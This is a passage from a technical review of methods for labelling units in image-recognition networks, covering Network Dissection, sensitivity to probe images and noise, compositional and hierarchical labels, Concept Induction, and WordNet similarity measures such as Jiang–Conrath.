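They don't say what share of the pictures was wrong for each concept, or whether the errors were already in Broden or came from the cropping. Many of the 27 concepts are small things such as knobs and eyebrows, and a crop around a small outline could easily show mostly something else, but small size doesn't explain "bedroom". The 16% figure therefore can't serve as an error rate for Network Dissection's labels. It could also be too low for the crops themselves, because the manual check covered only the concepts on which SigLIP did worst.

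### Probe images that differ from the training images

Even with correct labels for a full list of concepts, a unit's label may depend on which images are used. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how much this choice matters. They ran Network Dissection twice on the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, once with the part of Broden that comes from ADE (19,733 images) and once with the part from Pascal (10,103 images). They then compared the labels of the 123 units that passed the cut-off of 0.04 both times.

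About half of these units got very different labels. Ramaswamy and colleagues report 60 (49%) in their main text and 69 (56%) in the appendix. The next table gives examples, beginning with labels that agree.

| Unit | Label from ADE | IoU | Label from Pascal | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 445 | car | 0.201 | car | 0.093 |
| 9 | plant | 0.082 | potted plant | 0.194 |
| 318 | computer | 0.079 | TV monitor | 0.251 |
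| 384 | washer | 0.043 | bicycle | 0.201 |
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | horse | 0.171 |
| 446 | pool table | 0.193 | TV monitor | 0.086 |
| 257 | tent | 0.042 | bus | 0.279 |

In some of these pairs, the two concepts seem to share a shape. Unit 384, for example, may respond to circles, such as the door of a washing machine or the wheel of a bicycle. Seven of the 123 units have the label "pool table" with ADE, but with Pascal their labels are "airplane", "ceiling", "horse", "food", "bird", "motorbike" and "TV monitor". A procedure that groups units by their labels would treat these seven as near-duplicates with ADE but would spread them across categories such as animals, vehicles and furnishings with Pascal.

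The two collections use different words, such as "sea" in one and "water" in the other, so some of the disagreement is due to vocabulary. Concepts also differ in frequency, with dogs appearing in 12.0% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE images. The images are also composed differently. A Pascal image of a bedroom tends to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, whereas ADE shows the whole room.

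The units may be polysemantic, with each collection revealing a different one of their concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues reject this explanation because only 7 of the 69 units had an IoU above 0.04 for both of their labels. This check is weaker than it looks, since IoU depends on how common a concept is. Suppose a unit fires on 0.5% of all pixels and on 20% of the area of every dog. If a dog fills a tenth of any image it appears in, dogs cover 1.2% of the pixels in Pascal and 0.05% in ADE. The unit's IoU for "dog" is then 0.16 in Pascal and 0.02 in ADE, although it responds to dogs in the same way in both. A unit that responds to both dogs and pool tables could therefore fail the check only because one of these concepts is rare in a collection.

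The recall score in this example is 0.2 in both collections, which supports Massidda and Bacciu's choice. In practice, though, the score would still vary somewhat between collections, because the activation threshold depends on the probe images. A collection with many things that strongly activate a unit raises that unit's threshold and shrinks its masks everywhere else.

Directions have the same problem as single units. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested TCAV, which represents a concept as a direction, a weighted combination of a layer's units chosen to separate images with the concept from images without it. For each of 32 concepts, they found one direction with ADE and another with Pascal. The directions separated images well within their own collection, with an average AUC of 0.92 for ADE and 0.88 for Pascal (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). But the two directions for a concept had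 an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. In a layer with hundreds of units, many different directions can separate the same images, so neither direction is necessarily wrong, but it would be a mistake to call either one the network's direction for "rock" or "ceiling".

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe images that resemble the training images, and propose a way to measure the resemblance. They reset the network's final layer and retrained it on the probe images to reproduce the original network's predictions. For a network trained on Places365, the new layer matched 75.7% of the predictions on ADE and 63.7% on Pascal. This suggests that ADE is closer to Places365, although the comparison isn't quite fair because ADE has nearly twice as many images to learn from. The figure was 89.3% for a bird classifier whose probe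 and training images came from the same dataset, so by this measure neither ADE nor Pascal closely resembles Places365.

### Noise in the probe images

In *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) added Gaussian noise to the images in Broden, the probe dataset. They then ran Network Dissection again on VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, trained on Places365. The noise had a standard deviation between 0.01 and 0.05, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Even at 0.05, the pictures look unchanged. The table gives the percentage of units whose label changed.

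| Layer | Noise of 0.02 | Noise of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 7th convolution | 0% | 0.8% |
| 10th convolution | 1.2% | 6.1% |
| 13th (last) convolution | 5.9% | 17.8% |

In the last layer, which has 512 units, this amounts to about 30 changed labels at the lower noise level and about 90 at the higher one. No labels changed in the two earlier layers that Srivastava and colleagues tested. The 28% reported in the paper's abstract for noise of 0.02 is the result for MILAN, a method that writes a free-text description of each unit.

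The type of noise also affects how many labels change. Bernoulli noise, which takes only two values, changed 12.5% of the last layer's labels at a level of 0.02 and 41.6% at 0.05. Fewer labels changed when only some of the images had noise, with bell-curve noise of 0.05 in a fifth of them changing 4.5% of the labels.

Network Dissection's labels are therefore fairly robust to mild noise, and some of the changes may be harmless. A label changes whenever the second-best concept overtakes the best, and a very small change in score is enough if the two are close. Srivastava and colleagues define a unit's label as its best concept, with no minimum score, so they may have counted changes in labels that Network Dissection would have discarded as too weak. Massidda and Bacciu keep every concept that scores above a cut-off, so the order of the concepts does not matter, although small changes in score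 can still add or remove a concept close to the cut-off. Nobody seems to have repeated the noise test with the recall score.

Deliberate tampering changes labels far more effectively than ordinary noise. Srivastava and colleagues also calculated, for each image, the small change that would most reduce a unit's activation on its current concept and increase it on another. By altering 2,532 of Broden's 63,296 images, each by at most 3 steps out of 255 in any pixel value, they changed a unit's label from "bus" to "bed", with an IoU of 0.17 for "bed". Changes of up to 4 steps in less than 10% of the images gave new labels to 96% of the units they tested in the last layer. An auditor therefore can't rely on labels computed from images that the network's developer supplied.

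### Masks from a segmentation model

Several of these problems arise because outlining objects by hand takes a lot of work. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) replaces the human outlines with those of a segmentation model, a second network that assigns a concept to each pixel. People still have to outline objects in the images that the segmentation model learns from (here, those of ADE), but the model can then produce masks for any number of new images.

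This makes it possible to choose probe images that match the training images. Bau and colleagues examined a VGG-16 trained on Places365, using 36,500 Places365 images that had not been used to train it. They scored each unit against 1,825 concepts and set the threshold so that 1% of the unit's activations exceeded it, instead of 0.5%. In the last convolutional layer, the units matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

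The longer list is less of an improvement than it seems, because most of its concepts are halves of objects. Bau and colleagues report that the segmentation model detects 335 objects, 1,452 parts, 25 materials and 11 colours (these add up to 1,823, not 1,825). They created 1,340 of the parts by drawing a box around each connected region of an object and counting its top, bottom, left and right halves as four new concepts. Without these halves, the list has 483 concepts, far fewer than Broden's 1,197. It also includes no textures or scenes. A unit whose concept is absent from the list has the same problem as before.

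The halves are also crude. If a lamp post hides the middle of a bus, the bus becomes two regions, and the "left half" of the second region is near the middle of the bus. The halves would be of little use for grouping with WordNet, which has no entry for the left half of a bus.

The segmentation model makes many mistakes. Its average IoU with human outlines is 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. A unit that fired on exactly the pixels where people see an object would match the model's mask only as well as the model matches the human outlines, so its IoU would be about 23% for an average object. Some of the lower scores in this version of Network Dissection are therefore due to errors in the masks, not to the units.

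Segmentation errors can also raise scores. If the segmentation model tends to mark the water around a boat as part of the boat, a unit that fires on that water will score higher as a boat detector. Two networks trained on similar scenes could easily share this tendency, and more images would not remove the error because the model would keep making it.

One safeguard is to test a unit on images that people have labelled independently. Bau and colleagues did this for unit 150, which had an IoU of 0.09 with the segmentation model's masks for "airplane". They used the unit's strongest activation in each image to separate ImageNet's two airplane classes from its other classes. This classified images correctly 85.6% of the time, with airplanes and other objects given equal weight, which in this case supports the label without relying on the segmentation model.

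## Extending labels to broader and combined concepts

Network Dissection labels a unit that responds to both cats and dogs as "cat" or "dog" if the dataset has no masks for "animal", and either label covers only part of what the unit responds to. Massidda and Bacciu build the "animal" mask from existing masks. Other methods use the network itself to locate a concept, combine concepts into logical formulas, or search a much larger hierarchy of concepts.

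### Mask propagation

Every cat and every dog is an animal, so their pixels belong in the mask for "animal" too. Massidda and Bacciu therefore define a parent's mask as the union of its children's masks:

L_animal = L_cat ∨ L_dog ∨ …

They apply this rule all the way up WordNet. If the labels are correct, a propagated mask contains nothing false, but it may be incomplete, like the mask for "toy" that lacked the teddy bears.

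Since Broden has only 672 object labels, at least 505 of the 1,177 concepts (43%) get their masks from propagation. In AlexNet, propagated concepts made up more than half of the concepts that IoU aligned with units, even at small cut-offs, which is a somewhat larger share than in the full list.

Size is a likely reason, because a concept that covers less than 0.02% of the pixels cannot reach an IoU of 0.04, but several such concepts together can. Duplicates may also inflate the count. If dogs are the only canines with labels, "canine" has exactly the same mask as "dog", and any unit that aligns with one also aligns with the other. Counting both adds a concept without adding any information about the unit.

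Massidda and Bacciu found a similar effect for directions they trained to detect one concept each. As they raised the cut-off, propagated concepts made up a growing share of the concepts that still passed it.

### When the broader label scores higher

Suppose the only animals in the images are cats and dogs, which cover 100 pixels each and don't overlap. One unit fires on 150 pixels, of which 60 show cats, 60 show dogs and 30 show other things. A second unit fires on 80 pixels, of which 60 show cats and 20 show other things.

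| Unit | Score | cat | dog | animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (cats and dogs) | IoU | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| First (cats and dogs) | Recall score | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Second (cats only) | IoU | 0.50 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Second (cats only) | Recall score | 0.60 | 0 | 0.30 |

For the first unit, the IoU for "cat" is 60 / (150 + 100 − 60) = 0.32, because the 60 dog pixels count as errors. They count as hits for "animal", so the IoU rises to 120 / (150 + 200 − 120) = 0.52. For the second unit, the broader label only adds pixels on which the unit doesn't fire, so the IoU falls. Choosing the label with the higher IoU therefore gives "animal" for the unit that detects both cats and dogs, and "cat" for the unit that detects only cats.

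Propagation can also label a previously unlabeled unit. If cats and dogs cover 100 pixels each, and a unit fires on 1,000 pixels, 40 of them on cats and 40 on dogs, its IoU is 0.038 for either animal, just below the usual cut-off of 0.04. Its IoU for "animal" is 0.071, so it gets that label.

This can't happen with the recall score as long as the children's masks don't overlap. Let n₁ and n₂ be the areas of two children, and r₁ and r₂ the unit's recall scores for them. The unit fires on n₁r₁ + n₂r₂ of the parent's pixels, so

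recall score of the parent = (n₁r₁ + n₂r₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

This is an average of the children's scores, weighted by area, and an average is never higher than the highest value in it. A unit that fires on 60% of 100 cat pixels and 20% of 300 dog pixels has a recall score of 120 / 400 = 0.3 for "animal". Under recall, then, a unit gets the label "animal" only if it also gets the label of at least one particular animal. (Overlapping masks are an exception. If two children share a region on which the unit doesn't fire, that region lowers both their scores but counts only once for the parent, whose score can then be higher than either.)

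The table also shows a risk in grouping units. With cut-offs of 0.04 for IoU and 0.2 for recall, the second unit gets the label "animal" under both scores, although it never fires on a dog. Massidda and Bacciu keep every concept above the cut-off, so a unit that detects only cats could be grouped as an "animal" unit. The risk is smaller in a dataset with many kinds of animal. If cats made up a tenth of the animal pixels, the unit's recall score for "animal" would be 0.06, below the cut-off. A stricter rule would accept the broader label only if its IoU is higher than that of every child concept.

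### HINT

Wang, Lee and Qi (2022), in *HINT*, also use WordNet to study broader concepts, but they need no outlines. HINT stands for "hierarchical neuron concept explainer". Its concepts are the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and the broader concepts above them, such as "canine", "mammal" and "animal". The method analyses one layer at a time:

1. For an image that shows a concept, calculate how strongly a small change at each location of the layer's activation maps would affect the network's output for that concept. Average the result over several noisy copies of the image, combine it across units and rescale it to run from 0 to 1. Locations with a value of at least 0.5 are the concept's "responsible regions", and the rest are background.
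2. Train a linear classifier to tell the concept's regions from the background and from the regions of other concepts. Its input is the list of all the units' activations at one location.
3. Score each unit by its Shapley value, a measure from game theory that divides the credit for a joint result among the players. A program repeatedly picks a random set of other units and measures how much the classifier's output changes when the unit joins them.
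4. Rank the units by their scores. Wang and colleagues show the top ten for each concept.

In a late layer of VGG-19, unit 445 contributed most to "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore", and also to "canine". The network's training labels were only the names of specific classes, such as "husky", so it had found features that these classes share without the label "animal". The classifier for "mammal" reached an F1 score of about 0.8 in this layer, but only 0.04 in a much earlier one.

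The ranking has no minimum score, so every concept has ten top units, even in the early layer where the classifier barely works. The regions also come from the network, so they mark what it uses to recognise a mammal, which may not be the mammal itself. Unit 199 is a top unit for both "bird" and "car", and the bird classifier responds to the wheels of cars.

To check the scores, Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on the highest-ranked 10%, 20%, 40% or 80% of a layer's units and used them to find objects in images. An image counted as correct if the predicted and true boxes had an IoU above 0.5. The table compares the best of the four settings with the best specialised method they list.

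| Network | Bird images: HINT | Bird images: best other method | ImageNet: HINT | ImageNet: best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 66.6% | 69.3% | 66.1% | 52.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.2% | 73.7% | 70.7% | 54.5% |
| Inception v3 | 56.2% | 70.7% | 58.7% | 55.2% |

HINT did this without training on the bird images, unlike the other methods. In VGG-16, a tenth of the units located birds about as well as four fifths of them (66.6% against 64.8%), while in ResNet-50, using four fifths instead of a tenth raised accuracy from 60.2% to 80.2%. Wang and colleagues conclude that few units in VGG-16 but most in ResNet-50 are responsible for "animal". If most of a layer contributes to a concept, a label for a single unit describes only a small part of how the network represents it.

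The results support the claim that the selected units detect animals as a set. Even the smallest set for VGG-16 has about 50 units, so the results don't show that any one unit detects animals. HINT also can't handle concepts below ImageNet's classes, such as a dog's leg, or concepts missing from the hierarchy.

### Logical formulas

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) describes a unit with a formula, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". A program can compute the formula's mask pixel by pixel from the masks of its concepts, then score it with IoU like any other label. Mask propagation is a special case, because the mask for "animal" is the mask of one long formula, "cat OR dog OR …". The concepts in that formula are fixed in advance by WordNet, whereas Mu and Andreas use a search to choose them.

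They use beam search, which follows only the most promising candidates:

1. Score every single concept and keep the ten best.
2. Extend each of the ten with every concept in the list, using AND, OR and AND NOT, and score the results.
3. Keep the ten best formulas and repeat until they reach the maximum length.

Checking every formula for every unit would take far too long. The last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365 has 512 units, and the list has 1,105 concepts. With three connectives, these concepts form more than 12 billion formulas of length three, counting different orders separately.

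The mean IoU for this layer was 0.059 with single concepts and rose to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. For example, the best single concept for unit 106 is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The best formula of length ten adds baseball fields, tennis courts, volleyball courts and others, excludes football fields, and reaches 0.17. The unit seems to detect sports grounds in general.

But longer formulas would raise IoU even if they explained little. Suppose a formula has an IoU of J, and a new concept does not overlap with it. If the unit fires on a share r of the new concept's pixels, adding the concept with OR raises the IoU whenever r / (1 − r) is greater than J. At an IoU of 0.059, the unit only needs to fire on 5.6% of those pixels. This is more than the 0.5% expected by chance, but a unit that does not fire on 94% of a concept's pixels can hardly count as its detector.

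Mu and Andreas therefore also read the formulas of 128 randomly chosen units and sorted them by hand.

| Kind of formula | Example | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts related in meaning | various towers | 50 |
| Concepts that look alike but are unrelated in meaning | cradle OR autobus OR fire escape (vertical rails) | 28 |
| A concept with exceptions | (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 10 |
| Unrelated concepts | none of the above patterns | 40 |

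A hierarchy like WordNet can capture at most the first kind, which accounts for 39% of the units. It has no close common parent for cradles, buses and fire escapes, so Massidda and Bacciu's method would treat a detector of vertical rails as a unit with several unrelated labels. But a propagated mask can include every animal in a large dataset, which a formula of ten concepts can't do.

Beam search can also miss the best formula, for example when the formula's first two concepts score too low to stay among the ten. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* presents an algorithm that always finds the best one. The algorithm counts pixels with one label separately from pixels with several, and uses the counts to compute an upper bound on the IoU of a formula and its extensions, so it can rule out many formulas without scoring them. When concepts overlapped, between 10% and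 40% of the formulas from beam search were not optimal.

This guarantee covers only formulas that use each concept once and are built by adding one concept at a time, which excludes "(A AND B) OR (C AND D)". The formula with the highest IoU is also still subject to everything that affects IoU, including its tendency to rise with formula length.

### Formulas for weaker activations

The usual threshold keeps only the strongest 0.5% of a unit's activations, so a formula doesn't describe the unit's weaker activations. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divide each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges using k-means, a standard method for grouping similar values. They then search for a formula of three concepts for each range.

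Five searches per unit would be slow, so the program estimates each formula's IoU before calculating it. The estimate uses the sizes of the masks, the smallest box around each concept and the largest box inside it. It is never lower than the true IoU, so the program can skip a formula whose estimate is below the scores it has already found and still get the same result as the full beam search. On average, the search calculated the true IoU of 129 formulas per unit instead of 39,656, and the time for one formula search fell from over an hour to under two minutes.

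The next table gives the results for the last layer of ResNet-18. A range is "unspecialised" if the search also produces its formula, such as "black OR blue OR grey", for untrained networks.

| Activation range | Mean IoU | Unspecialised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 0% |

The least informative formulas score highest. Weak activations and common colours both cover much of every image, so they overlap well even if the unit has not learned to detect colour. An IoU of 0.27 for the weakest activation range is therefore worse evidence of a concept than 0.09 for the strongest.

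In the middle ranges, some units respond to more specific concepts as the activation gets stronger. Unit 455, for instance, responds to streets in increasingly particular settings. Other units respond to different subjects in different ranges, like unit 368, whose formulas include windmills, closets and amusement parks. La Rosa and colleagues judged about 85% of 128 units to be polysemantic over their full range, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found for the strongest activations. Both figures depend on what the readers considered related, and a unit described by five formulas has more chances to include an unrelated concept than a unit described by one. Still, a group built from labels at the 0.5% threshold may leave out much of what its units respond to.

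### Formulas with a free choice of concepts

All these formulas use concepts from an annotated dataset. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) removes this limit by letting the user write a list of concepts, sorted into sets such as species, colours and body parts. CAT-Seg, a segmentation model that accepts any words as labels, then gives each pixel the most likely concept from each set. The rest of the procedure is unchanged, with five activation ranges and formulas of up to three concepts.

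On the ADE images, which have human outlines, the scores changed little when CAT-Seg's masks replaced the human ones. For the strongest activations of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, the mean IoU was 0.079 with CAT-Seg's masks and 0.070 with human masks. The higher score doesn't show that CAT-Seg's masks are more accurate, because each IoU measures agreement with a different set of masks. The labels differed more than the scores. The two versions shared 86% of their labels for the weakest activations but only 56% for the strongest.

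Some of these differences are harmless. One unit got the label "CD player" from the human masks and "video player" from CAT-Seg's. La Rosa and Gilpin tried to reconcile such pairs by replacing both labels with a common parent from WordNet, as mask propagation would. This worked for only 4% of the concepts and failed for "cushion" and "pillow". Other differences are errors, such as CAT-Seg marking vertical tanks as arcade machines.

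The method is most useful where no suitable outlines exist. La Rosa and Gilpin examined a ResNet-50 trained to recognise bird species. The older method, using ADE's images and human outlines, gave some of its units labels such as "pool table" (IoU 0.328) and "car". The new method's formulas described birds when it used the bird images and a list of species, colours and parts.

A hundred people then rated the concepts on a scale from 1 to 5. On the bird network, the new method scored 4.30 for relevance to the task, compared with 2.59 for a version whose segmentation model was limited to fixed labels and 1.51 for the older method. The fixed-label version scored higher than the new method on whether the concepts appeared in the highlighted regions (3.83 against 3.32), probably because its labels included "bird", which raters would rarely mark as absent from a picture of a bird.

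If a formula looks wrong, the user can add concepts and run the search again. One unit had the label "trade name", but its images seemed to show shops and shop windows, which aren't labels in ADE. After La Rosa and Gilpin added them, the search included them in the formula and the IoU rose. Adding a concept that doesn't match the unit should do no harm, because the search will leave it out. But someone still has to think of the right concept, and until then the search may attribute the pixels to a similar one.

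### Concept Induction

Concept Induction avoids outlines altogether by comparing whole images. Dalal, in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction over Background Knowledge*, applies it to the 64 units of a fully connected layer in a ResNet50V2 trained to recognise scenes. The procedure for each unit is as follows:

1. Run 1,370 annotated ADE images through the network. Images that activate the unit to more than 80% of its maximum are positive examples, and images below 20% are negative examples.
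2. Match the objects listed for each image to classes in a hierarchy of about 2 million classes derived from Wikipedia. As *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024) explains, an image with a "door" among its objects is linked to the class "door".
3. Search for descriptions that fit as many positive examples and as few negative ones as possible. The hierarchy allows a broader class to cover images that have no specific object in common.
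4. Use the best description as a search term on Google Images and collect up to 200 pictures. Confirm the label if at least 80% of the pictures set aside for this step activate the unit.

Twenty labels passed. In a statistical test on the remaining pictures, those for 19 of these labels activated their units significantly more strongly than pictures for other labels did. Dalal concludes that Concept Induction outperforms two alternatives, but the counts don't clearly show this. Labels from the language model GPT-4 passed both steps for 25 units. CLIP-Dissect, which uses a model trained on images and text, had only 8 confirmed labels, all of which passed the test.

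The method has since worked on other networks. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) used the SUN2012 images and confirmed labels for 32 of 64 units, 29 of them with significant differences. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) replaced the Wikipedia hierarchy with one built from measured properties of the images. It also left out images that did not activate the unit at all and held out 30% of the images for validation.

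Labels for whole images do not record where a concept appears, so a unit that responds to the sky around tall buildings could get the label "skyscraper". Comparing the unit's activations with outlines of the buildings would probably prevent this error.

### Error margins

The 80% rule in step 4 measures recall, so it ignores how the unit responds to images without the concept. Unit 0 passed with the label "building" because 89% of the building images activated it, but so did 72% of the other images. In *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024) therefore add an error margin, the percentage of images without the concept that still activate the unit. They calculate it at several activation levels, given as shares of the unit's maximum. They also consider units with related labels together, counting only images that activate all of those units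 at once.

| Concept | Units | Images with the concept, any activation | Images without it, any activation | Images without it, above 20% | Images without it, above 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| buffet | 62 | 83.6% | 32.7% | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| central reservation | 43 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 58.0% | 19.7% |
| skyscraper | 22 | 99.4% | 54.9% | 21.9% | 1.0% |
| skyscraper | 22 and 63 | 96.9% | 36.4% | 5.5% | 0.4% |
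| skyscraper | 22, 26, 54 and 63 | 80.6% | 13.1% | 0.9% | 0.02% |

Using four units instead of one reduces the error margin for "skyscraper" from 55% to 13% when any activation counts, but the share of skyscraper images that activate every unit used also falls, from 99% to 81%. This is some evidence that units with related labels are more informative together than alone.

Dalal and colleagues mistakenly interpret the 12.4% for "buffet" as the share of detections that would be wrong. It is the share of images without a buffet that activate the unit above the 20% level. The share of wrong detections also depends on how common buffets are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images show a buffet and all of them activate the unit above that level. About 1,225 of the other 9,900 images (12.4%) would too, so more than 90% of the detections would be wrong. Their interpretation would be right only if almost half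 of all images showed a buffet.

They also tested whether the margins hold for new images. They had Mechanical Turk workers complete the labels of 1,050 ADE images, then compared error rates on the ADE and Google images for 33 concepts or combinations of concepts at four activation levels. The rate on ADE was significantly lower in 72 of the 132 comparisons, 13 of them at any activation, 15 above 20%, 21 above 40% and 23 above 60%. For some concepts it was clearly higher. At the 20% level, unit 62 fired on 25.8% of the ADE images without a buffet, about twice its error margin, and the rate for "crosswalk" was 16.4% on ADE, compared with 6.8% on the Google images.

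A final test over all activation levels found a highly significant improvement on ADE, but it included only the comparisons that had already passed. It left out cases like "buffet", so it doesn't show that the margins hold in general.

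## Measuring how similar two concept labels are

Massidda and Bacciu link two labelled units only if their concepts are similar enough, so they need a similarity score for every pair of concepts. They use the measure Jiang and Conrath (1997) proposed in *Semantic Similarity Based on Corpus Statistics and Lexical Taxonomy*. The measure combines the positions of two concepts in WordNet with how often they occur in ordinary text.

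### The standard WordNet measures

The simplest measure counts the links between two concepts. The path from "cat" to "dog" runs through "feline", "carnivore" and "canine" and has four links. This measure treats every link as an equal step in meaning, but the steps in WordNet vary in size. Jiang and Conrath point out that a single parent in the plant section can have several hundred children, while other sections are sparse. They cite earlier work in which link counting agreed well with people's judgements of medical terms but was less accurate on a hierarchy as broad as WordNet.

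The Wu–Palmer measure also depends on how deep in the hierarchy the two concepts' closest shared ancestor is. Two concepts that share a specific ancestor, such as "carnivore", get a higher score than two that share only an ancestor near the top, such as "object".

Other measures replace depth with information content, which comes from word counts in a collection of texts (a corpus). Let P(x) be the probability that a noun picked at random from the corpus refers to concept x or to anything under it. The information content is

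IC(x) = −ln P(x)

Every mention of a cat also counts as a mention of a carnivore, so a concept is never less likely than the concepts below it. The top node has a probability of 1 and an information content of 0. In the formulas below, c is the lowest common ancestor of a and b. If there are several, c is the one with the highest information content.

path similarity = 1 / (1 + number of links between a and b)

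Wu–Palmer = 2 · level(c) / (level(a) + level(b))

Resnik = IC(c)

Lin = 2 · IC(c) / (IC(a) + IC(b))

Jiang–Conrath distance = IC(a) + IC(b) − 2 · IC(c)

This example compares them using invented values. "Cat" has a probability of 1/1000, "dog" 1/500, "carnivore" 1/250 and "roof" 1/1000, and the common ancestor of "cat" and "roof" has a probability of 1/2. Counting from the top, "cat" and "dog" are on level 14, "carnivore" is on level 12, "roof" is on level 8 and the common ancestor of "cat" and "roof" is on level 4. The last column is 1 divided by the Jiang–Conrath distance.

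| Pair | Path | Wu–Palmer | Resnik | Lin | Jiang–Conrath similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog, carnivore | 0.33 | 0.92 | 5.52 | 0.94 | 1.44 |
| cat, carnivore | 0.33 | 0.92 | 5.52 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| cat, dog | 0.20 | 0.86 | 5.52 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| cat, roof | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

All five measures rate "cat" and "roof" as the least similar pair. Resnik's measure gives the other three pairs the same score because it depends only on the common ancestor. Jiang and Conrath give a similar example, in which "bicycle" is as close to "fork" as to "tableware". Path length and Wu–Palmer give the two carnivore pairs equal scores because the links are the same. Lin and Jiang–Conrath give them different scores because they also take into account how specific each concept is.

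### Deriving the Jiang–Conrath distance

Jiang and Conrath start with a single link between a child and its parent. The link should be short if the child makes up much of the parent, so they look at the probability that something is an instance of the child, given that it is an instance of the parent. For "cat" and "carnivore" this is (1/1000) / (1/250) = 1/4. The length of the link is the negative logarithm:

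−ln (P(child) / P(parent)) = IC(child) − IC(parent)

The links from a to the common ancestor c add up to IC(a) − IC(c), because the intermediate terms cancel. The links from b likewise add up to IC(b) − IC(c). The distance is the sum of the two, IC(a) + IC(b) − 2 · IC(c). For "cat" and "dog" it is 6.91 + 6.21 − 2 · 5.52 = 2.08.

The original formula also has optional factors that adjust a link's length for the depth of the parent, its number of children and the type of link. With these switched off, only the information content remains. The distance can then be written as

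distance = ln (P(c)² / (P(a) · P(b)))

A distance is small for similar concepts, so it must be converted into a score that is high for them before it can serve as a similarity. Jiang and Conrath subtracted it from the largest possible distance. WordNet software normally takes the inverse, as in the table above. Papers can be confusing on this point. For example, *Description and Evaluation of Semantic Similarity Measures Approaches* (2013) prints the distance itself under the name "Sim". Applying a minimum similarity to that formula would link dissimilar concepts and leave similar ones unlinked.

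Massidda and Bacciu's article doesn't specify the corpus, the base of the logarithm or how it converts distances to similarities. They most likely took the inverse of the distance. If they had subtracted it from a maximum of, say, 25, "cat" and "roof" would score over 12, and cut-offs below 1 would exclude hardly anything. Base-2 logarithms make all distances 1.44 times as long as natural logarithms do, which lowers the similarity of "cat" and "dog" from 0.48 to 0.33.

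### Pairs that pass the published cut-offs

Massidda and Bacciu describe two groups in detail. They required a similarity above 0.2 for clothing units in AlexNet and above 0.7 for animal directions in ResNet-18. If similarity is the inverse of distance, calculated with natural logarithms, these thresholds correspond to distances below 5 and 1.43. The next table adds "animal", with an invented probability of 1/50.

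| Pair | Distance | Similarity | Above 0.2 | Above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog, carnivore | 0.69 | 1.44 | yes | yes |
| cat, carnivore | 1.39 | 0.72 | yes | yes |
| carnivore, animal | 1.61 | 0.62 | yes | no |
| cat, dog | 2.08 | 0.48 | yes | no |
| cat, animal | 3.00 | 0.33 | yes | no |
| cat, roof | 12.43 | 0.08 | no | no |

For a concept and its ancestor, the distance is the logarithm of the ancestor's probability divided by the concept's. A cut-off of 0.2 allows an ancestor to be up to 148 times as probable as the concept, while a cut-off of 0.7 allows it to be only up to 4.2 times as probable.

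The stricter cut-off almost rules out links between separate kinds of the same thing. If no mention counts towards both a and b, their probabilities add up to at most P(c), where c is their common ancestor. Their product is then at most P(c)²/4, so the distance is at least ln 4 = 1.39 and the similarity is at most 0.72. A similarity above 0.7 requires a and b to account for nearly all mentions of c, split no more unevenly than about 60 to 40. Cats and dogs, for example, would pass only if mentions of other carnivores were very rare.

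The published groups fit this. For the animal group, Massidda and Bacciu show the concepts "animal", "vertebrate" and "placental", each of which contains the next. The clothing group, which uses the looser cut-off, has "trouser", "sweater" and "shirt" side by side under "garment". So the cut-offs 0.2 and 0.7 differ in the kind of relation they allow as well as in strictness, and this affects the shape of the groups.

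Identical labels have a distance of 0 and therefore infinite similarity, so they pass any cut-off. According to the documentation of Wn, a Python library for WordNet data, two different concepts also have infinite similarity if they and their common ancestor are equally frequent. This happens with "dog" and "canine", for example, if dogs are the only canines in a corpus.

### Agreement with human judgement

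Jiang and Conrath tested their measure on 30 pairs of nouns that people had rated for similarity in an earlier experiment. Its scores had a correlation of 0.828 with the ratings, the highest of the methods they compared. When another researcher repeated the rating experiment with new participants, the two sets of human ratings had a correlation of 0.885, which is about the best one could expect of a program.

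However, the correlation of 0.828 comes from only thirty pairs. Its approximate 95% confidence interval is 0.67 to 0.92, so the measure could be as good as a second group of people or much worse. The full formula also has two adjustable settings, for depth and for number of children. Most software uses a simpler version, which may do slightly less well.

Budanitsky and Hirst (2006) ran a more practical test in *Evaluating WordNet-based Measures of Lexical Semantic Relatedness*. They used five measures to find and correct spelling mistakes that produce another real word, such as "diary" for "dairy". A spelling checker that only has a word list can't catch these, but a program that measures relatedness can detect that "diary" has little to do with nearby words such as "milk" and "cheese". They found that the Jiang–Conrath measure worked better than those of Resnik, Lin, Leacock and Chodorow,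 and Hirst and St-Onge.

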